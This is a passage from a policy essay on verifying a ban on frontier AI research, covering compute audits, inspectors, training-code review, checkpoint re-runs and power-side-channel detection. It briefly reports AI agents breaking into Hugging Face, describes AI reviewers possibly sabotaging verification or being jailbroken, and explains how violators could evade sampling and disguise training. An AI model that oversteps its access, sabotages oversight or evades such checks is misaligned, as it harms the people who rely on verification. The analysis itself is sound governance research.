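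Davidson disputes how much scale dependence would slow a developer whose supply of chips stopped growing. The slowdown looks large if progress is measured against a very old method, because training budgets have grown enormously since. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare this year's methods with last year's, which would mean that only one year's growth distorts the result. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, an apparent gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale, matching the result with the old ones would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain, so most of the progress would remain without extra chips.

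The numbers are not proof by themselves, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. The argument also concerns developers that already have enormous clusters. If it is right, a state with a large secret data centre could keep improving its methods for years without buying another chip, and inspectors who monitored only chip sales would not detect it. The argument applies less to a group with eight H100s, which would need a year to do a hundredth of the computation in Davidson's 2025 run.

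### How many people could do it

The people who do the research also leave traces, because they draw salaries, travel, talk to friends and sometimes disappear from public research. Scher repeats the draft treaty's rough estimates of how many people might matter, which range from thousands (only technical staff at the leading AI companies) to tens of millions (every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company). Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure, because few people have the skills to advance the frontier.

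A verification authority could track where 30,000 people work and interview a fair number of them each year, but it could not do this for 30 million. But a short list would miss people. The transformer paper had eight authors, and a list of well-known researchers drawn up a few years earlier might not have included all of them.

Scher expects a criminal ban to drive most people and investors out of the field, and informally estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 30,000 people had worked on it full time, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. Scher calls the estimate speculative. Those who carried on would also be harder for inspectors to find, because they would be the people most willing to break the law and presumably the most careful about hiding their work.

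### When AI does the research

These estimates assume that people do most of the work. By late 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) were doing a large share of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth by what the usage would cost at list prices.

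Agents are also finishing more of the work alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, a task close to what a ban would forbid. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. A hidden project that made the same upgrade might need little more than half as many human hours for such a task.

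METR has also assessed Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably explains most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

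As AI agents do more of the research, it leaves fewer human traces. Posts have declined in an internal OpenAI channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents were solving the problems. Without those conversations, there are fewer messages to find and fewer colleagues who might remember the work or report it.

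But the project uses more inference. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used more than $7,000 of inference a day, at list prices. Five people working at that rate for 250 days would use nearly $9 million of it. If they bought it from an AI company, the company would see the spending and might hold a transcript of everything the agents had written. Inspectors would learn far more from that transcript than from an engineer's notebook. A careful violator would avoid this by running a downloaded model on private chips, so outsiders could see only the hardware and its electricity use.

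Running AI agents to do the research may leave little trace. Scher notes that inference needs relatively few chips and that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. But a project with eight H100s would have to divide them between the agents that think up experiments and the experiments themselves. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding agents would not help much, and the project would need a larger, more visible cluster. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how much experiments limit progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic has vastly more chips than a small secret laboratory would.

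For now, such a laboratory would also need some experts. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scher expects that experts will no longer be needed if AI becomes capable enough before an agreement takes effect. A violator would then need only chips and a copy of the model, and tracking tens of thousands of researchers would reveal much less.

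However, automation would make some monitoring easier to accept. Reading everything an engineer types is a serious intrusion, and many countries' laws would limit it. Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections, so inspectors at a known company might get permission to read every line its agents write.

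## Inspecting known laboratories and their records

AI companies already keep many of the records an inspector would want. They log the jobs run on their chips so that teams can share the chips, save old versions of code so that engineers can undo mistakes, and keep years of internal messages. An inspector would have difficulty getting access, checking whether the records are complete, and spotting a small forbidden project among thousands of permitted ones.

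For example, a declared organisation with 100,000 H100s might still be allowed to serve its existing models and do some safety research. Inspectors would first secure access to its buildings, computer systems and staff. They would then count the chips and check that its logs account for what those chips did. Next, they would sort the logged work into permitted and forbidden, pick some projects to examine closely, and question the people who ran them. If the answers were inconsistent, inspectors would need an agreed way to demand an explanation and, eventually, to tell the other government.

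### Whole-Lab Inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) sets out the most ambitious plan for access, called Whole-Lab Inspection. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees and examine hardware by hand. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, which is roughly what a company's head of information security can see. They might direct the company's own AI agents, or outside agents they trusted, to search this material for possible violations.

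AI Frontiers argues that people can monitor an international slowdown without waiting for new inventions. Sceptics often say that a slowdown must wait for devices that can monitor chips without revealing secrets, and that a determined government could defeat the devices available soon. AI Frontiers claims that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. It compares the difficulty of hiding an unapproved training run from resident inspectors to that of getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing.

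The comparison seems fair for a large training run, because thousands of chips would be busy for weeks and many employees would know why. It works less well for an experiment on eight chips. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors looking for forbidden research start with the jobs that use the most compute, which would put the eight-chip experiment near the bottom of their list.

The claim also assumes that inspectors can tell whether the company's logs are honest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They think interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that states could get around checks built into or attached to chips until engineers have done much more research. They also limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several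 months. So governments could send inspectors now without new technology, but the inspectors might struggle to convince a suspicious government at home that they had seen everything.

### Trade secrets and classified sites

To let inspectors look for a forbidden training method, a company would have to let a rival government read its most valuable code. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads at military bases, but those inspectors learned much less because the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

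AI Frontiers answers that the secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on their company's internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, or break into the computers. On this view, a capable state could already steal most of what an inspection would reveal.

This is partly true, but spies usually get fragments and risk arrest, while an inspector would have a searchable archive and employees obliged to explain it. Under a ban, the company could no longer use an unreleased method to train a better product, so it would lose less by revealing the method. But a government with a hidden project could gain a lot, and its own inspectors might pass the method on to it. Software that scanned the code and reported only violations would reduce such leaks, if both governments trusted it.

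Classified sites are a harder problem because an army or intelligence agency might run AI in data centres that no foreign inspector may enter. Defenders of Whole-Lab Inspection reply that large data centres are difficult to hide, so each side would at least know which sites it could not inspect, and could apply pressure as governments do when a country bars inspectors from a uranium enrichment plant. AI Frontiers mentions export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, and cyberattacks on training runs as possible forms of pressure.

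Such threats might persuade a government to open a site, but until it did, nobody outside would know what was happening there. Both countries also have military computing that they would refuse to show, so if a treaty treated every closed site as a violation, both would probably be in violation from the first day. Negotiators could instead limit the number of chips at closed sites. This would constrain large training runs there, but the limit would have to be implausibly low to prevent small experiments.

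### Accounting for the chips

The most detailed plan for checking a company's logs comes from the debate on pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is used as reported, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. A week later, Larsen and Dean published a four-step procedure: log, classify, disclose and verify.

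The company would begin by building a database of every job on its chips. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). The other details depend on the kind of work:

- For research, the entry names the job's owner, code and datasets. It also links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
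- For customers' use of a model, it records the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether any of that text will feed into training.
- For the company's own use of a model, it records much the same, plus links to any AI research jobs that the model launched.
- For software that watches other jobs, it records which ones.

The links matter because agents do so much of the research. If an agent starts forty experiments overnight, an auditor can trace them all to one job and its owner. The database would also keep transcripts of what people and models wrote, except where the company has promised a customer not to retain them. In those cases the auditor would know how much text went through the model but not what it was about.

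An auditor can check this database against the number of chips. Over two weeks, 100,000 H100s provide 33.6 million chip-hours. If the logged jobs and the recorded idle time add up to 33.1 million, half a million are missing. There may be an innocent reason, such as broken chips or faulty logging software. But an inspector enforcing a research ban could not be satisfied with this gap, even though it is only 1.5% of the total, because it would be enough for about 700 experiments of 10^21 FLOP, a size that was enough for half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

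The totals can also balance if the company logs a forbidden job as something else or records busy chips as idle. Inspectors on site could check by picking racks at random, reading the serial numbers, and asking to see what those chips were doing at a chosen time. Power meters would help show whether chips recorded as idle were busy. Baker and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which sensors estimate how much computing a data centre has done and inspectors compare this with the declared jobs. This method needs better models of how much power each kind of job should use, and tests that can detect code written to deceive the check.

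Scher suggests that software could also classify jobs by their power draw, memory use and the organisation running them. Cloud companies already offer customers tools for a similar task, detecting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Mining is easier to recognise, though, because a forbidden training experiment may use the chip in exactly the same way as a permitted one.

### Classifying and publishing the work

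In the second step, the company converts its different chips to a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to label each job as capabilities work or not. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle. The table gives Larsen and Dean's example of the result, before and after a company shifts compute away from capabilities. The second row covers work for customers that later feeds into training, which Larsen and Dean count towards capabilities.

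| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work therefore falls from 66% to 20%.

The third step is to publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The company would explain its methods, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate its error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from those it had labelled as not advancing capabilities.

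Larsen and Dean want companies to publish all this where lying carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect some benefit even before an audit, since a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would probably have it checked internally first.

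In the last step, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company could also distort its figures without explicitly lying, by using outside compute or describing capabilities work as something else. Larsen and Dean estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if people tried hard to defeat the system. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

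An error of 6 percentage points would be tolerable for pacing. If a company reported that 15% of its compute went to capabilities work and the true share was 21%, the true share would still be far below the 66% in the example. The same error would be very large under a ban, because 6% of 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, in about five days.

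Much of the error would come from classification, because the company knows its work better than the auditor does. For safety research, AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the problem by making companies publish their code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then pay for all the work and share the benefit with every competitor. This is a clever incentive for pacing, but it would backfire under a ban, because a company that discovered a forbidden method would have to publish it.

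### What a sample of 30 can catch

Larsen and Dean would draw the 30 projects in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as many chip-hours would be twice as likely to be drawn. Suppose an auditor always recognises a violation in a project that is drawn. If forbidden work uses a share *f* of the compute in the pool, each draw misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that at least one of the 30 draws finds it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^30.

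In the "after" column above, 11% of the company's compute goes to other research, which would be 11,000 of its 100,000 H100s. The table shows what happens if part of this compute goes to forbidden work, both for a single sample and for a year of fortnightly samples in which the work never stops.

| Forbidden share | H100s in constant use | Chance of detection, one sample | Chance of detection, one year |
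|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 550 | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 110 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.07% | 8 | 2% | 43% |

Repeated sampling is good at detecting sustained work. Even eight chips in constant use would have nearly a 50% chance of being detected within a year. But an experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes eight H100s only 3.6 days. It would use about 0.02% of the pool's compute in the fortnight in which it ran, and the sample would have about a 1 in 180 chance of including it. A team that ran ten such experiments in different fortnights would have about a 95% chance of avoiding detection.

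Drawing every project with equal probability would hardly help. If the company ran 5,000 projects in two weeks, 30 draws would have about a 0.6% chance of including a particular one. Auditors would do better to choose projects for a reason, such as new training code, a sudden change in a team's work, or a tip from an employee.

It is also optimistic to assume that auditors recognise every violation. If they recognise only half of the violations they sample, the 79% in the table falls to 53%, just as it would if the forbidden share were halved. They would probably recognise even fewer if they read only the company's descriptions and not the code. The sample also covers only work the company has labelled as other research, so a forbidden experiment logged as customer service would never be sampled.

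The alternative to sampling is to have AI read everything. METR tried something like this when it investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and an unsanctioned message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse this material, and OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

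This was the cost of investigating one incident, though inspectors looking for a new training method could use cheaper software to discard most of the irrelevant text. Hall and Thompson worry more about reliability than cost, because METR could not be sure that its AI was accurately reporting what the other AI had done. Inspectors would have the same problem, and more reason to doubt the reports if they followed AI Frontiers' suggestion to use the inspected company's own agents.

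### Questioning staff and following up

An inspector who works in the building can ask people what they are doing. Suppose a job is logged as a test of a misuse filter, but the code changes how a model learns. The inspector could ask the engineer to explain the change, then ask a colleague the same question before the two could agree on an answer. An honest engineer could often clear this up in five minutes. Such questioning is much less formal than the interviews under Article IX of the draft treaty, and it works best when the inspector already has a particular job in mind.

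Companies could also have to run monitoring software on employees' work devices, with inspectors overseeing it. Scher notes that similar software is common in companies and in classified government work, and that only the outside inspectors would be new. Software could analyze most of what employees write without a person reading it. If states feared that researchers would evade the monitoring, they could require researchers to work in secure rooms without personal devices, and inspectors could compare entry records with network activity. Employers already use some of these methods to catch staff who secretly work a second job.

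Monitoring on this scale would be unpleasant for the people monitored, and it would still miss ideas that researchers worked out outside the office. It would be more useful for detecting tests of those ideas on the company's chips, because running a test there would require writing code and starting a job. Inspectors would not see tests run on private machines.

Some discrepancies will remain after the questions, and most of them will probably be mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one job in 1,000, a company running 20,000 jobs a day would produce 20 false alarms daily. Inspectors who reported them all to a rival government could wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying compute use between rival states, calls for an agreed escalation procedure that separates technical errors from malice. An inspector might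 first ask for the missing record, then for a repeat of the job under observation, and then for access to the machines. The company would have a deadline at each stage so that it could not delay indefinitely.

### Living on site

Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They watch daily operations and check that the operator follows the rules. Federal regulations give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid the operator from warning staff that an inspector is coming.

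Several AI evaluators want similar access to AI companies for reasons unrelated to a ban. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. The problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, and a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Most forbidden research would likewise happen before there was a product to test.

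Inspectors can miss problems even when they are permanently on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had continued for years despite the presence of resident inspectors, and a later review found that the commission had failed to follow up on warning signs. The operator did not want the corrosion, whereas a laboratory that broke a research ban would be trying to hide its work.

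The nuclear inspectors also work for their own country's regulator. A closer precedent for inspectors from a rival state is the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and their Soviet (later Russian) counterparts lived beside a plant in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely around the factory. An employee can leave a laboratory with a new training method memorized, so AI inspectors would need far more freedom inside than either superpower allowed.

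Finding enough inspectors would also be hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends audits that cover a whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. It says that this would require rapid growth in the number of auditors and credible oversight of them. A research ban would make both needs more pressing, because few people can recognise an important new training method, and those who can could probably also use one. A ban would put many of these people out of work, so the verification authority could hire some, but it would then have to watch its own staff.

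### Keeping records for inspectors

Organisations could instead keep records of their meetings, code changes and chip use, and give inspectors whatever they requested. Scher thinks this would be easier than stationing auditors on site, and more acceptable to the companies, but would provide weaker evidence. The organisation would decide what to record, and inspectors would have to know what to ask for. They would also be unable to observe suspicious behaviour, such as a team going quiet whenever an inspector walked past.

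The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a version of this approach. Its members must declare relevant activities to the international body that monitors the treaty and give inspectors access to a facility's records. Inspectors can compare those records with the materials that enter and leave a chemical plant. For an AI company, Scher suggests comparing the records with its products. If a company's chatbot suddenly became much cheaper to run and the records showed no reason, inspectors would ask why.

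Records would be harder to falsify later if the company kept a cryptographically signed ledger of its code. The company could run every version of the code through a function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and give the hash to inspectors that day. The hash does not reveal the code, but if the company altered the code months later, perhaps after a tip-off, the altered version would produce a different hash and inspectors would know. The ledger would not reveal code that the company had never entered.

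The two approaches could suit different organisations. A handful of companies with enormous clusters could each have several resident inspectors, who would learn the site's normal operations and could follow up an unusual job the same day. A university department with 20 H100s does not need a resident inspector, and there would be too many such departments to give each one. It could keep a ledger and expect occasional visits, in which an inspector would pick a few entries, ask for the code behind them, and check that it produced the right hash, but would then still have to work out what the code did.

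## Reviewing training code for new methods

Once an inspector has the code for a training run, and a hash to show that nobody has altered it, someone still has to decide whether the code uses a forbidden method. Scher suggests reviewing runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown when the ban began and that matter for frontier AI. This novel-method review would look for the results of banned research when somebody tried to use them in a large model. The research itself may have happened months earlier on eight chips in another country, and the review would not find it.

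Scher gives only an outline, but a full procedure could have four steps:

1. When the ban begins, the verification authority freezes a register of known methods.
2. Anyone planning a training run above a set size submits the code and records of the data.
3. Software compares the code with the register and lists the differences.
4. Human experts examine any differences that the software can't explain.

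The draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP could serve as the set size.

Published papers and public code would supply most of the register. Companies also have unpublished methods, and if the register left these out, a method that a company had used for years would look new. A company that didn't want to disclose these methods could deposit a hash of all its code on the first day, and reveal the relevant file only if a reviewer later questioned a method. The authority should probably accept only methods with records of earlier tests. Otherwise a company could have an AI model write ten thousand untested methods the night before the ban, and later claim that any of them was old.

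### An example

Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model that summarises medical records. The software matches the network design and most of the settings to entries in the register, but it flags the optimiser and the data.

The optimiser is the part of the code that calculates how far to adjust each parameter after each batch of examples. Many optimisers keep a separate step size for every parameter. The one under review sorts the parameters into groups that share a step size, and re-sorts them as training goes on. The register contains optimisers with shared step sizes, but none that re-sorts the parameters during training.

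The experts would first look for innocent explanations. An old optimiser can look new if an engineer has renamed its variables or merged two steps, so the experts could run it and the registered optimisers on the same numbers and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, the experts have to decide whether the change is relevant to frontier AI, which it probably is, because it would work in any language model. They don't have to show that it makes training faster. This helps because testing for a speedup would be the kind of experiment the ban forbids, and a small test might give the wrong answer for a large model.

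Inspectors would also ask where the optimiser came from. Few engineers would risk an untested optimiser in an expensive run, so the company's chip logs should contain some experiments with it. If the logs contain none, somebody may have tested it elsewhere, and the inspectors would have a named engineer to ask about a possible hidden project. Meanwhile, the company could go ahead with a registered optimiser.

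The data was flagged because computer code makes up 9% of the training text, compared with 4% for the company's previous model, and because a new program has scored web pages to decide which ones to keep. Developers change proportions all the time, so the extra code would normally be fine. But Scher mentions that an agreement might cap code at 5% of the training data to stop models from becoming good at AI research. Under that rule, the company would have to remove nearly half of the code.

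The scoring program is easier to miss, because the training code only reads the pages that the program kept. A reviewer who had only the training code couldn't tell how the company chose those pages. The company would therefore also have to submit the programs that prepared the data and list any models that generated part of it.

### Why a hidden project might need a monitored cluster

A secret laboratory with 16 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, can perform about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a month, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish the same run in a month, but inspectors would be monitoring it. Scher therefore expects small covert projects to do their research on hidden chips and then want a monitored cluster for the large training run. Whether they rented one or found a cooperative company, they would have to put the new method into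 code that inspectors review.

The review does not cover training on unmonitored chips. A state with a large secret data centre could do the research and training there without submitting any code, and Scher explicitly says the mechanism can't prevent this.

The review also becomes less effective as the hidden research succeeds. If the secret laboratory made its training six times as efficient, its 16 chips could match that five-year run in about ten months. After another sixfold gain, they could do so in under two months, and the laboratory would have little reason to use a monitored cluster. The review is most useful against a project that has found one or two good ideas and needs a lot of chips to benefit from them.

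### Checking that the submitted code is what ran

A dishonest company could submit an ordinary optimiser and run the new one. Checking the submitted file against the company's ledger of hashes would not expose this, because the file would match its hash.

Much of the work on this problem goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed keeping two sets of records. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at different stages, called checkpoints. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. If some chips had trained an undeclared model, the developer would have no honest transcript that matched those chips' snapshots.

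Inspectors can test whether a transcript is honest by re-running parts of it. If they start from the same checkpoint and use the same code, with the same data in the same order, they should arrive at almost the same parameters as the developer did. Small differences remain because chips don't always round numbers in the same way. Inspectors can express the error as a fraction:

error = (distance between the two end points) ÷ (average distance travelled from the starting checkpoint)

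Suppose that between two checkpoints the parameters of the medical model moved 10 units, both in the original run and in the repeat. If the end points are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%, which could be rounding. If the company secretly used the new optimiser, they might be 4 units apart, an error of 40%. (These distances are invented, and inspectors would have to measure how much rounding matters on the chips in question.)

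This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If the company saved 1,000 checkpoints at regular intervals, each segment between them took 5 × 10^19 FLOP. Eight H100s could repeat one segment in a little over four hours and 30 segments in five and a half days, using 3% of the original computation. If the company used the undeclared optimiser throughout, repeating any one segment would reveal it. Even if the company used it in only a tenth of the segments, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

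The developer must not be able to predict which segments of a training run the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientists' training runs, the developer first publishes a combined hash of a batch of checkpoints. A random number generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a shared ledger, then selects the segments. The developer can't go back and alter only those segments, and can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage.

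### Proofs of training data

Re-running training is a reliable check only if the developer has not made up a false history that also leads to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a protocol meant to make this harder. Published attacks on earlier methods relied on choosing convenient starting parameters or data, so the protocol requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data.

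Choi and colleagues also found a way to check every segment with little compute. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer declares that a model trained on certain documents between checkpoints 400 and 401, the advantage on those documents should jump at checkpoint 401. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and other small language models with up to a billion parameters. The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. But the researchers do not claim that their methods are provably secure, and they expect to miss changes that affect only a few documents. They also assume that the verifier can see the data and the model and will keep them secret, but a company might not trust a rival government to do that.

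This memory test also probably wouldn't reveal the change to the company's optimiser, because a model should remember recent text whether it learned with an old optimiser or a new one. The test could help confirm the company's list of documents, but inspectors would still have to re-run some segments.

Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that the test also misses extra data, because a model trained on everything the developer declared plus a secret collection still remembers the declared documents. Their prototype records a compact fingerprint of the model before and after every update, and repeats about 1% of the updates during training. In their experiments, it almost always detected changes to the data that were large enough to meaningfully affect the model's behaviour. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.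 It should also detect an undeclared optimiser, because it repeats each sampled update with the program the developer declared.

The low overhead is encouraging, although DeepSeek-V3 has more than 300 times as many parameters. The security is more doubtful, because the prototype relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify this program. That may be reasonable for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government with a skilled intelligence service might well be able to do so.

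Cryptography could remove the need to trust such a program. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training update and combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. These systems are slow. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters, and *OVIG* (2026) describes current proofs as too computationally demanding for routine use on large models. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proofs conceal the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure is being proved. An inspector could therefore look for a new optimiser, but the company would have to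 reveal it.

None of this is ready to install. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that snapshots on chips are one to five years away, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says proofs of training need more research. Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, so reviewers would still need to read the code even after a successful re-run.

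Governments also need somewhere to re-run the computation. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that rival states can't realistically trust the same complex chips. It proposes that devices on the data centre's cables record hashes of the traffic, and that only the hashes leave the site. The other government could later pick some hashes at random and challenge the company to produce the original data in a sealed room at the data centre. Each side would repeat the computation under the control of its own computer, and no result would leave the room unless the two agreed. The company would fail the challenge if it couldn't produce the data. If the repeated computation gave a different answer, inspectors would investigate, because the cause might be a fault.

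### AI reviewers

Scher suggests that an AI model could do the first review of code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only whether it found a violation. This would protect trade secrets and save scarce experts time. Each government could use its own model in the sealed room. The working draft points out that governments could also repeat old reviews with better software, so a violator would have to guess what a reviewer might notice years later.

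The closest evidence on accuracy comes from a related task, finding places where a scientific paper and its code disagree. Inspectors would do something similar when comparing a company's description of a run with the code. *SciCoQA* (2026), by Tim Baumgärtner and Iryna Gurevych, collects real disagreements, many already reported on the code-sharing site GitHub or in attempts to reproduce the papers. The best models in its original tests found only 46% of them.

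*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a team of AI agents. Some agents start from the paper and look for the matching code, while others start from the code and look for the matching description. They then discuss apparent mismatches between the two and discard trivial ones. The table compares this system, also called Dude, with a single agent and a simpler team, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The last column comes from a separate test on 20 recent papers.

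| Reviewer | Known disagreements found | Share of reports that were correct | Correct and incorrect reports on 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 29 and 3 |
| Simple team | 75.0% | 74.2% | 46 and 21 |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 45 and 3 |

Single agents had the most trouble with things the code did but the paper left out. This is worrying, because a company with a secret method would also leave it out of the description. Dude made its largest gains on these omissions, and newer models would probably do better. But these results come from ordinary research papers, and a company that expected an inspection would try much harder to hide a method. Liu and colleagues want people to make the final judgement even in ordinary peer review.

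The share of flags that are correct would fall if nearly everyone kept to the ban. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 runs, of which five use a forbidden method. If it catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs, it will flag four violations and about 50 honest runs. Experts could examine about 54 runs much more easily than 1,000, but a government that treated every flag as proof of cheating would usually be wrong.

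Someone would also have to check the AI reviewers. Scher worries that they might lack the skill, sabotage the verification, or be jailbroken by text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. The authority could test their skill by secretly removing a known method from the register and submitting code that uses the method, which the reviewers should then flag as new. Nobody would need to invent a forbidden method for this test, although a familiar method is probably easier to recognise than a truly new one.

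To protect against sabotage and jailbreaks, the authority could use models from different developers and have experts check the code from a random sample of the runs that the models had cleared. It would also have to confirm that the models saw the right code, by comparing the hash of the code they read with the hash in the training record. The authority would need to guard the models too, since a model that can recognise an important new method might also be able to invent one.

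### Telling training from other work

Code review covers only the runs that a company submits. To find training that it didn't submit, inspectors could monitor the chips.

Training has a distinctive physical pattern. When a model answers a question, the chip runs only a forward pass, from input to output. In training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update was the easiest part to recognise, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for its memory and draws less power.

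Researchers in one study clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and trained a classifier to tell training, inference and other computing apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used built-in sensors that measure things like power, temperature and memory use on nine types of chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded an H200 doing only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. In all three studies, researchers also disguised training as something else.

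| Study | Main result | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false positives | 43–87% detected for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88% detected for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |

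Built-in sensors are cheap to use, but the owner of the chips could send inspectors false readings unless the hardware prevented it. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it. Kimpson's method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal, without any sign of a problem.

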